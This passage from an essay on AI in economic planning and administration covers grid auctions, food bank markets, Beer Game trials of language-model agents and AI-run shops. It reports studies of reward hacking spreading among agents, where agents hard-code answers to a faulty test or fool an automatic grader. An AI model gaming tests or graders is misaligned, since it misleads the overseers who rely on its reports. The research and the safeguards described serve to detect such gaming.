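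Forethought also wants AI to follow the law even when its operator tells it not to. If a minister ordered a benefits agent to stop lawful payments to one district, the agent would refuse and alert an independent body. This would replace some of the protection that society loses when clerks no longer handle the claims. However, the law is often unclear, and in a constitutional crisis two authorities may both claim to be acting legally. An AI that settled such disputes itself would be taking power from elected officials. Continuing the existing payments until a court ruled would be safer, although a leader who controlled the legislature could still change the law.

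Another safeguard is to set an end date for an AI system's authority, as legislatures already do for some emergency powers. If the authority lapses every two years, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas under an ordinary delegation its opponents need a majority to take it away. The difference matters most when politicians are evenly divided or reluctant to act. But renewal can become a formality, particularly if nobody knows how to manage without the system.

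An expiry date is therefore of little use without a manual fallback. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system in the 1980s to decide when its shops should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". A manager who has only followed instructions may struggle to take over when the instructions stop. Hospitals could prepare by ordering essential supplies without AI for a few days each year. They would lose some efficiency on those days but would find out whether the fallback worked.

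People could plan the supply of saline by hand, but not the supply of ten million products. If an AI planner ran a whole economy, the realistic fallback would be the market it had replaced, and a market needs owners, contracts and people used to setting prices. A country that wanted to keep this option would have to leave a substantial part of its economy outside the plan.

### What dividing control would cost

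Divided systems are harder to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that n separate units need n(n − 1) links if each deals directly with all the others, but only n if they all deal with one centre. A network of 100 depots would therefore need 9,900 links without a centre and 100 with one. In a shortage, separate ordering agents might also compete for the same stock.

A country can avoid most of this coordination work without having a single centre. Four regional centres with 25 depots each would need 112 links, 100 to the depots and 12 among themselves. The regions could share stock data and agree in advance how to ration saline. They would sometimes still do worse than one excellent planner, for instance by moving stock too slowly across a border. That seems acceptable for essential goods, because separate centres protect against a failure everywhere at once, but probably not for office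 stationery.

Competition is a harder problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that let AI make more decisions. States face similar pressure from their rivals. Multiple suppliers do not remove this pressure, and may increase it if they compete to offer the most autonomous agents. Forethought accepts that developing AI in one central project could reduce racing, fund more safety work and protect models better from theft, but advises against centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

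Common rules can help within a country. If every hospital supplier must keep a tested fallback, no supplier gains an advantage by dropping it. No authority can impose such rules on rival states, which may suspect each other of cheating. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Dividing control is therefore better supported as protection against a coup or a supplier's failure than as a way to stop people's influence from shrinking.

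Supporters of AI can also reply that power is already concentrated. The Baxter factory came to dominate the US supply of IV fluids without superintelligent AI. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Human staff are also an unreliable check, since officials and soldiers have carried out many terrible orders. An AI agent that always refused illegal instructions might protect people better than a clerk who is afraid to refuse.

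This is a good argument against assuming that human administration is safe. AI could even spread power in some places by giving small hospitals planning tools that only large ones can afford now. But a leader who wants to misuse a human administration has to keep thousands of people obedient, and any of them may talk to a journalist. To misuse an automated one, he may only have to change an instruction. Whether AI makes abuse harder or easier would then depend on who can change its instructions and whether anyone else would find out.

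## Can a planner do without market prices?

The argument over this question has been mostly theoretical, but there is some evidence. One recent simulation directly compares a planner with markets. Power grids, food banks and shop chains already plan centrally on a smaller scale, and the Soviet Union and Chile tried to plan whole economies. In each case, much depends on where the planner gets its numbers.

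### A simulated planner and two simulated markets

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes a computer model of an invented economy with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner, an ordinary market and an augmented market each try to supply the same population. The planner starts from the input-output equation, which economists also use to study real economies:

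x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d lists the goods people want for their own use, A is a table of how much of each product goes into one unit of every other, and x is what industry must produce in total. Total output has to cover both what people want and what industry uses up along the way, so x = Ax + d. The equation above is the same statement solved for x. (I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1.)

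Suppose an economy makes only electricity and steel. Each unit of steel uses up 0.5 units of electricity, and each unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of steel. If people want 40 units of electricity and 100 of steel, the planner can add up the inputs round by round:

| | Electricity | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | 40 | 100 |
| Inputs needed to make that | 50 | 8 |
| Inputs needed to make those inputs | 4 | 10 |
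| All later rounds | 6 | 2 |
| Total output | 100 | 120 |

Of the 100 units of electricity, 60 go to the steelworks and 40 reach people.

In the full model, the planner has to estimate demand, with an average error of 3.3%. The planner caps each sector's output at its capacity and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms produce more when their margins are higher, and prices rise wherever there is a shortage. The augmented market has smoother prices and a larger buffer against shortages.

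A scoring program combines 11 kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single "loss". Lower is better. These are the averages over 25 ways of weighting the harms:

| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five test worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every world under every weighting, and in 100 further worlds. Fernández Salguero also searched for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption and bad data that would defeat the planner. In the closest case, the planner's loss was still 4% lower than the augmented market's, though the search took only 18 steps in each type of world.

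### Why the planner always won

The model favours the planner in several ways, so Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is superior. Only the planner uses the production table. Firms in the two markets do not buy inputs from one another, so a steelmaker that needs more electricity cannot get its supplier to produce more.

The model also places its 140 firms in the 150 sectors at random. In a representative world, 61 sectors (40.7%) have no firm at all, and no firm can move into one however high the price goes. High prices therefore can't draw firms into sectors with shortages, which is the main thing they are supposed to do. In a simulated fuel crisis, the ordinary market left 78% of essential demand unmet, while the planner left 8%. Much of that gap probably comes from the empty sectors and from the planner's rule of supplying essentials first, which neither market has.

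The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner cannot lose points for seizing property or refusing appeals. Innovation appears only as a penalty that grows under certain attacks. Neither the planner nor the firms can invent anything, so a new product like the Walkman could never appear. The planner also receives the true production table and every sector's true capacity, facts of the kind Hayek thought no planner would ever have.

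A less obvious flaw is that the scoring program compares a sector's total output with what people want, as if industry used none of it. Capacity is normally only 8% to 45% above what people want. In the two-sector economy, where people want 40 units of electricity and 100 of steel, capacity might be 50 and 125. The planner would aim for 100 and 120, and the program would record output of 50 and 120. Both figures exceed what people want, so it would record no shortage. But if homes received their 40 units of electricity, the remaining 10 would make only 20 units of steel, and the power stations would use half of that. People would get 10 units of steel instead of 100.

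The simulated firms benefit from a similar error, since they make goods without any inputs, so it is hard to say whether the firms or the planner gain more. But the planner's low loss does not mean that a real economy could carry out its plan.

Fernández Salguero sets out what a fair test would need:

- The planner and the firms face the same production methods, stocks and delays, and firms have to buy their inputs.
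- Firms can enter a new sector if they pay the cost of setting up. The planner also has to pay for new factories and wait for them.
- Everyone sees only what someone in their position would see, often late and with errors, and can lie about it.
- The scoring program works out rights violations and corruption from what each side does.
- Both sides can develop new products and methods, and both can fail.
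- The model uses data from at least one real country, and an independent team designs some of the test worlds after the competing programs are final.

Markets should also be allowed emergency reserves and public purchasing, which real market economies use in a crisis. Fernández Salguero expects that the planner would then no longer win every time.

### How a grid operator finds its prices

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, so somebody must coordinate all the power stations at once. In the six states of New England, that is the job of ISO New England. Its staff do not pick the plants themselves, as ISO New England's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) explains. They run an auction, and software selects the winners. ISO New England's *An Overview of New England’s Wholesale Electricity Markets* describes the process for the following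 day:

1. By 10:30 in the morning, plant owners submit offers. These state how much power they would supply at which price, what it costs to start the plant, and the lowest and highest output at which it can run. Utilities and other buyers submit bids.
2. The operator adds a model of the network, a list of lines that are out of service, and the reserves it needs in case a plant fails.
3. The software decides which plants will be on in each hour, then how much each of them will produce.
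4. The same calculation produces a price for each location.

On the day itself, the operator recalculates every five minutes.

Local prices differ mainly because power lines have limited capacity. Suppose a city needs 90 megawatts. A rural plant offers power at $30 per megawatt-hour and a city plant offers it at $80, and each can supply 100 megawatts. The cheapest plan uses only the rural plant and costs $2,700 an hour. But if the line into the city can carry only 60 megawatts, the city plant has to supply the other 30, and the total rises to $4,200.

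One more megawatt-hour would now cost $30 in the countryside and $80 in the city, so those are the two local prices. The $50 difference is the line's shadow price, the amount one more megawatt of line capacity would save each hour. New England has 900 such pricing points, according to ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set*.

The software can calculate the $50 without anyone trading space on the line, but only from the $30 and the $80. Engineers can measure how fast a plant can raise its output. Its costs are harder to determine, because they depend on what the owner will pay for fuel, and the price of gas can rise from one day to the next.

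The payment rule encourages honest offers. Every plant that runs at a given location gets the same price, normally the one offered by the most expensive plant needed there. If an owner's power costs $30 to produce and the owner asks for $40, the higher offer gains nothing when the price is $80 and loses a profitable sale when the price is $35.

This fails when a plant has no competition. The city in the example cannot do without its own plant, so the owner could ask for $300. *Economic Inefficiencies of Cost-based Electricity Market Designs* (Munoz, Wogrin and colleagues, 2017) notes that US markets replace bids with audited costs when an owner has this kind of local market power. Some Latin American systems, particularly those with many dams, use audited costs instead of competitive bids.

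A planner can therefore run a grid without competitive bids, but it still relies indirectly on market prices. An audit of a gas plant must include what the owner pays for gas. A dam has no fuel bill, but its operator can value the stored water by the fuel it will save later, which also requires a fuel price.

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, estimates that adopting markets between 1999 and 2012 lowered US grids' production costs by 5%, increased electricity trade between areas by 25%, and cut the cost of running uneconomical plants by 16%. Under the older arrangement, engineers in each local area decide which plants to run. About a quarter of US electricity was still produced this way in 2022, according to the American Economic Association.

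These figures compare many small planners with a few large auctions, so part of the gain may come from the larger area each auction covers. Cicala also stresses the value of joining separate utilities. A single planner with good cost data for the whole region might have achieved some of the same savings.

Electricity is also unusually easy to plan. Megawatt-hours are interchangeable, and most buyers in New England's day-ahead auction agree to take a fixed amount at any price, so the operator does not need to know how much a household values its lights. Plant owners, rather than the daily calculation, decide whether a new plant is worth the money, and a separate auction pays them to have enough capacity available in future years.

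### Food banks that bid with invented money

Feeding America, a US charity, distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it assigned the food centrally, using a formula that ranked food banks by how much they had received relative to the number of poor people in their areas. When a company offered a truckload, the charity called the food bank at the top of the list, which had four to six hours to accept.

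The formula achieved what its designers wanted. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, found that a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food by weight. But the formula treated a pound of potatoes much like a pound of cereal. The charity supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

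Prendergast, an economist, joined a committee to redesign the system. One food bank director on the committee told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee nevertheless agreed on a market with an artificial currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food and other goods within the system. The charity gives each food bank shares according to need. Food banks bid for truckloads in two sealed auctions every weekday, and each night the system redistributes the spent shares according to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly. A food bank can also earn up to 2,000 shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

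The bids showed differences that the formula had not accounted for. A pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors. Food banks that focused on cheaper foods received 66% more of them than under the old system. They also received 10% more of the expensive foods, because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent. The socialist director became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

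*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) estimates that the change made the food 21% more valuable to the food banks, a gain of $115 million a year. Collecting food from closer locations saved another $16 million, and donations rose by over 100 million pounds. *Choice by Design* (Altmann) uses detailed bid records to simulate the old system and estimates a larger gain, equivalent to the charity having 32.7% more food to give. About 88% of food banks were better off.

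This is strong evidence against the old formula but weaker evidence against every central system. Altmann divides the gain into three parts:

| Change | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Offering every load to all food banks, not just about ten | 16% |
| Letting bids show how much a food bank wants a load | 36% |
| Allocating many loads at the same time | 48% |

A central planner could also consider every food bank for each load and allocate a whole day's loads together. It would still have to know what each food bank needed, which Feeding America did not know. But Altmann attributes about 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in the food banks' stocks. A shared inventory system could record most of those stocks, and AI could forecast how quickly each food bank would use them. Food banks would then have a reason to understate their stocks, so someone would need to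 check what they reported.

The auctions do not remove hard choices either. In November 2025, when a US government shutdown disrupted other supplies of baby formula, a truckload sold for 40,000 shares, while a load of snacks went for 3,000. A Missouri food bank lost the formula to one in New York that spent more shares than Missouri had in total, according to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025). The high price immediately showed how scarce formula was, but the outcome depended partly on which food bank had more shares, and that may not have been the one with the greater need.

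Prendergast thinks the system works partly because over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that is outbid today can try again tomorrow, but a hospital that has run out of saline may not be able to wait. The food is also donated, so nobody has to decide whether the land and labour used to produce it would have been more useful elsewhere. Feeding America's success therefore supports Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge much more than Mises's argument about capital goods.

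### Planning inside shop chains

The bakery chain Mrs. Fields was a sizeable planned organisation that used a central computer to tell its shops when to mix dough. In 1986 it owned all 350 of its shops and expected more than $100 million in sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*. Its computer system linked headquarters to every shop and calculated hourly sales goals, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

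Walmart applied central control to many more products. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how it began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so that managers there could see sales as they happened. By 1991 another system automatically generated each store's restocking orders and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters chose what each store would stock and negotiated with the manufacturers.

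Walmart's headquarters could send shampoo wherever it expected the most sales, without an internal market in which stores bid for it. But headquarters was planning only the steps between two market prices, the one Walmart paid the manufacturer and the one its customers paid.

Mrs. Fields also shows that good scheduling doesn't settle every decision. In 1993, burdened by debt and a fall in sales during a recession, the company agreed to give its lenders nearly 80% of the business in return for $46 million in debt relief, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993). Someone had to decide how many shops to open and how much to borrow, and those decisions depended on predictions of what people would buy years later. The company's debt troubles are not evidence that its software scheduled too much baking.

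### What computers could have fixed in Moscow and Santiago

Soviet planners relied mainly on "material balances", tables that compared the expected supply of each major product with its planned uses. In the electricity and steel economy, a planner who found a shortage of ten units of steel might raise the steel target by ten. That would require five more units of electricity, which would require another unit of steel, and so on. Planners working by hand could follow these effects through only a few rounds, so the supplies and uses in their plans often did not match.

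Modern computers would solve that problem, but they would not have stopped enterprises from padding their costs under the profit rule that Maltsev recalled, or from hiding capacity to get an easier target. A plan can also balance and still include a million pairs of shoes that nobody likes, because the input-output equation takes the list of wanted goods as given.

The control room in Santiago belonged to Cybersyn, a system that the British cybernetician Stafford Beer helped design for Chile's socialist government. Factories would send it their production data. Fernández Salguero, citing the historian Eden Medina, describes a system that flagged unusual figures and passed serious problems up to people who could deal with them. It was closer to an alarm than to a program that computes the best plan.

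*Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), published by FEE, a group that promotes free markets, points out that shortages and black markets spread while Chile was building Cybersyn. But the government was controlling the prices of thousands of goods at the time. If officials hold the price of bread well below what people would pay, shops will run out however quickly bakeries report their output. Faster computers could have brought warnings sooner, but they could not have ended shortages caused by price controls or prevented the 1973 coup. Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that a planner can do without market prices.

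### What AI would have to supply

Central optimisation works well when the goods are familiar, most of the equipment already exists, and someone outside the plan provides the costs or values. Grid operators get these from plant owners and fuel markets, Walmart from its suppliers and customers, and Feeding America from bids. Nobody has tested whether AI could produce equally good costs or values by itself.

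Some tests would be fairly cheap. Feeding America could collect stock records from its food banks, let an AI assign some of the loads, and compare how much food went to waste under the AI and under the usual method. A grid operator could have an AI estimate every plant's costs without seeing the owners' offers, then check how much more the resulting schedule would have cost than the one based on those offers. Good results would support Sandbu's claim that AI can predict costs and wants better than prices do, at least within one industry.

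Planning without any market for capital goods would be much harder to test. The planner might have to choose between a steelworks and a railway, and ten years could pass before anyone knew whether it had chosen well. A superintelligence might forecast better than any investor, but no one could confirm that until it had a record of such choices. The planner could also copy prices from abroad, as the Soviet bloc did in trade among its members. If the economy then prospered, it would be hard to tell how much the planner had worked out for itself.

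## How reliably AI agents run supply chains

A company that lets an AI agent do its ordering can still rely on market prices, so the agent only has to decide how much to order and when. Even that is hard, because goods take time to arrive and firms react to each other's orders. Most of the evidence on how well AI agents do this comes from a classroom game and a few small shops.

### The Beer Game

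Jay Forrester of MIT devised the Beer Game to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric, according to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, which pass beer down a line to customers. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next firm up the line, and the factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players may not talk, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Firms pay to store unsold beer, and they pay a penalty for orders they can't fill on time.

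Small changes in demand then tend to grow as they move up the chain. Suppose each firm wants to hold one week's sales in stock, judging by the latest order it received. To keep the example short, orders and goods arrive at once. Customers buy 4 crates a week until week 2, when they start buying 5:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
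| Retailer orders | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wholesaler orders | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distributor orders | 4 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Factory brews | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

In week 2 the retailer orders 5 crates to replace what it sold and 1 more to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees an order for 6, assumes this is the new level of sales, and orders 8. By the time the change reaches the factory, one extra crate sold has become 16 extra crates of beer, and the factory then stands idle for two weeks. This growth in the size of order swings from shop to factory is called the bullwhip effect.

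Delays make it worse, because a firm that waits longer for deliveries has to hold more stock. If each firm held two weeks' sales instead of one, the factory would brew 85 crates in week 2. Players also tend to forget beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. But if every firm in the table knew that customers were buying 5 crates, each would add only one crate to its stock, and the factory would brew 9 crates instead of 20.

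### AI agents in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), the same team replaced all four players with AI agents, each running on a language model. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

The best arrangement cut average costs by up to 80% compared with the student teams. The researchers' earlier article reported a 67% cut, with Llama 4 Maverick as the best model. The 80% figure comes from Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download.

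The choice of model mattered most. Without any help, agents using GPT-4o mini ran up about twice the students' costs. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B.

A budget limit also helped, cutting costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because it stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing a huge order. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen-3 4B.

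More data sometimes made the models perform worse. When the researchers added five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much it varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted these models. Figures on stock and on beer in transit helped little and often made the swings worse.

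*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite about stock. In its version of the game, sharing every firm's stock and unfilled orders made ordering steadier for all four groups of agents tested. The study used different models and more variable demand, so a company would have to test which data help its own agents.

### Same demand, different orders

The averages conceal some very bad games. These are the results for agents without any of the extra help:

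| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The last column shows the standard deviation as a share of the average. The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini beat the students on average, but its worst run cost far more than a typical student team's game. A hospital supplier may care more about that worst run than about the average.

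Customer demand was identical in every run, so the differences came from the agents. A language model picks its words partly at random, and the same agent might order 8 crates in one run and 9 in the next. Long and colleagues call the growth of such differences "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within one game, whereas agent bullwhip concerns how orders for the same week vary across many identical games. If q(k, t) is the order that firm k places in week t, and σ²(k, t) is the variance of that order across runs, agent bullwhip occurs when:

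σ²(k, t) > σ²(k − 1, t) or σ²(k, t + 1) > σ²(k, t)

Orders can become less predictable from one firm to the next up the chain, and at the same firm as the weeks pass. Long and colleagues found both effects with Qwen-3 4B. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the factory's differed widely. The pattern remained even when customers bought exactly 4 crates every week.

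One common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but the orders still varied widely between runs. Voting can remove random errors but not mistakes that most of the answers share, such as reordering beer that is already on its way. The supply chain also amplifies any remaining variation, so voting would have to remove nearly all of it.

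### Training and hard limits

Further training worked much better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play batches of simulated games with varied demand. After each batch, they adjusted the model to make it more likely to repeat decisions that had led to lower costs. They trained one model on all four roles, then had a copy of it run each firm using only that firm's information.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
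|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| With a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| After training in all four roles | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The spending limit achieved much of the improvement without any training. However, it capped spending at twice the total customer demand, which a real firm would not know in advance. Too tight a limit would also block a large order that the firm needs. Elsewhere in the same paper, a budget limit cuts costs by only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, so the benefit probably depends heavily on where the limit is set.

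Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone gave worse results than no training at all. The successful method also scored each decision by the firm's own later costs, so its advantage seems to come from having one model learn every role. To copy this, independent companies would have to pool their data or all buy the same trained model, and buying it would make them more dependent on one supplier. The researchers tested the model on the same game it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform if a port closed or a supplier went bankrupt.

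### Students are a weak comparison

All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest current models may well do better. The students are also a doubtful benchmark because many companies already use software to place routine orders, although Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers did about as well as students in the Beer Game.

Jiang and colleagues tested one such program, a simple rule that bases orders on recent average demand and goods in transit. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Agents using GPT and DeepSeek models did produce one, even though they were given the range within which demand would vary. The variance of their orders rose by between 74% and 82%. The stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, had lower costs and steadier orders overall, but they amplified changes in demand about as much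 as the weaker models.

A simple rule also did best in a small test by Happily Labs (2026), *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*. Over 32 weeks, four AI teams had an average cost of 4,709, compared with 1,814 for two human teams. The simple rule, in which every firm passes on the orders it receives, would have cost 1,472. Customers never bought more than 8 crates a week, but the AI factories' largest orders averaged 59.

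This was a single session with a small AI model, and some of the human players had played before. The company Happily also sells a product for improving communication between people, so it benefits from the finding that people coordinate better than agents. The result is still a useful warning against replacing a working ordering rule with a language model. A company could keep the rule for routine orders and use an agent to read messages that the rule can't, such as an email about a flooded road.

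In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) used the Beer Game to measure how giving agents more autonomy affects costs. The effect was weak and depended on a firm's position in the supply chain. More autonomy lowered costs for firms near the factory and raised them for firms near the customer. A manufacturer and a retailer might therefore disagree about how much autonomy to give their agents, even if both use the same model.

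Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to automate negotiations with many of its suppliers, according to Trumpler and colleagues. This shows that a major retailer is willing to delegate the work, but not how good the resulting deals are. The medicine trial in Sierra Leone did measure a benefit, but the system that produced it was not an AI agent.

### Shops run by AI

A shop is a harder test in some ways, because customers can lie and the shop can stock anything. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. The agent lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery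 times before it answered a request.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, which helped much less. The boss approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. For example, both were ready to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. People still had to approve purchases and stock the shelves. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system, they persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

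Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic run that experiment, has since opened larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent manages each one, and other agents handle procurement, logistics and messages to customers. In April 2026 Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the products and prices. It soon bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

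Five months later, only $60,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running Luna, the AI manager. One clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed another employee for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it had written.

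The most recent trial is a café in Stockholm managed by an AI called Mona. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, Mona noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food and kept only a wrapped chocolate ball that doesn't spoil. Office workers and families who came in for lunch left again. Andon has moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but in November the display case was still empty and the café was still losing money.

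Cutting waste to zero is usually a bad plan for a café. If a bun costs 10 kronor and sells for 30, a café that throws away one bun for every bun it sells still makes 10 kronor per sale. A person with ordinary business experience would probably have ordered fewer pastries rather than none.

These trials are too few to show how AI managers compare with human ones. New shops often lose money, and no trial included a matching shop with a human manager. Andon's founders expect better models to make a profit possible before the San Francisco lease ends, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The company now offers its management software to others, so it has a commercial reason for optimism, but the results so far do not make the software look good.

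### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a supply chain will often see one another's work, and they can copy bad habits from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct answer could pass. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report a task they could not complete. They could still pass the test by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected.

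When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too. When they saw only honest work, 4% cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna (unrelated to the shop manager called Luna), and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

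An AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats only partly solved the problem, because 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after later ones. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings held it to 12%.

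Something similar happened by accident at Google DeepMind, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

In logistics, the equivalent might be a carrier's agent that records late deliveries as on time because the tracking system accepts the entry. If other carriers' agents can see that this works, they may copy it. Vaid tested only programming problems, so the numbers may be quite different for deliveries, but the same safeguards would make sense. The tracking system should compare entries with an independent record, such as the customer's receipt, before accepting them. If it finds a false entry later, it should flag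 it publicly, since in Vaid's tests a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

### What greater intelligence could fix

Some of these faults look temporary. A more capable agent should remember its own attendance policy, check whether a contract is legal, realise that a café needs food and keep track of beer in transit. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut Beer Game costs by 70%. But performance doesn't depend only on general ability. The tiny Qwen-3 4B did much better than GPT-5 mini, and improved further after a few simulated games. Honesty may also depend more on how a company trains a model than on how clever it is.

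Even a superintelligent agent would have to wait for deliveries. Suppose a shop sells 4 crates of beer a week, keeps 4 spare, and each order takes two weeks to arrive. If demand suddenly doubles, the spare crates cover the first week, but in the second week the shop is 4 crates short, whatever the agent orders. A superintelligence might predict some surges, for instance from a weather forecast, and could work out how much spare stock is worth paying for.

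Greater intelligence could make incentive problems worse. Suppose ten hospitals each need 10 pallets of saline, but the supplier has only 50 and divides them in proportion to orders. A hospital that orders 20 will get more than its neighbours, so a clever agent will order 20. If all ten agents do this, each hospital still gets 5 pallets, but the factory receives orders for twice the real demand. Baxter largely avoided this in 2024 by basing each customer's share on its normal orders. Sharing true demand would also help, but a retailer may not want its supplier to know how badly it needs the goods when they next negotiate a price.

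Firms' orders would still affect one another. If many firms use the same model, they may all react to the same false report of a port closure on the same day. Better agents would make fewer such mistakes, but the rest could still spread through the whole chain. Anthropic acknowledges that very little is known about how agents behave in groups. Spare stock and limits on unusually large orders slow the spread, and when firms order weekly, a person usually has time to check the largest orders.

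A company can cheaply test part of an agent's reliability by letting it recommend orders for a year without placing them, then comparing its worst weeks with those of the existing software. This test would miss the bullwhip effect because suppliers don't react to orders that are never placed. To test the whole chain, the company would have to let the agent place real orders for a few products, with a cap on each order, and ask its suppliers whether their own orders had become steadier or more erratic.

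## What happened when governments automated decisions

Governments using automated systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas wrongly cut benefits or demanded money back from many thousands of people. The recipients bore the loss, whereas a shop owner bears the loss when their own AI agent buys too many candles. The governments' systems were far simpler than today's AI agents, and choices by officials or lawmakers caused part of the harm in each case.

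### False debts in Australia

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payments shrink as they earn more. The scheme later known as Robodebt was meant to find people who had reported too little. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what each person had reported (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). Anyone whose average was higher than their reported earnings had to show that the average was wrong, or the department sent them a bill.

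Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She correctly reports no earnings for the other half and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. For simplicity, assume that people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and that each dollar above that reduces their benefit by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
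| Mia's real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | A$50 |
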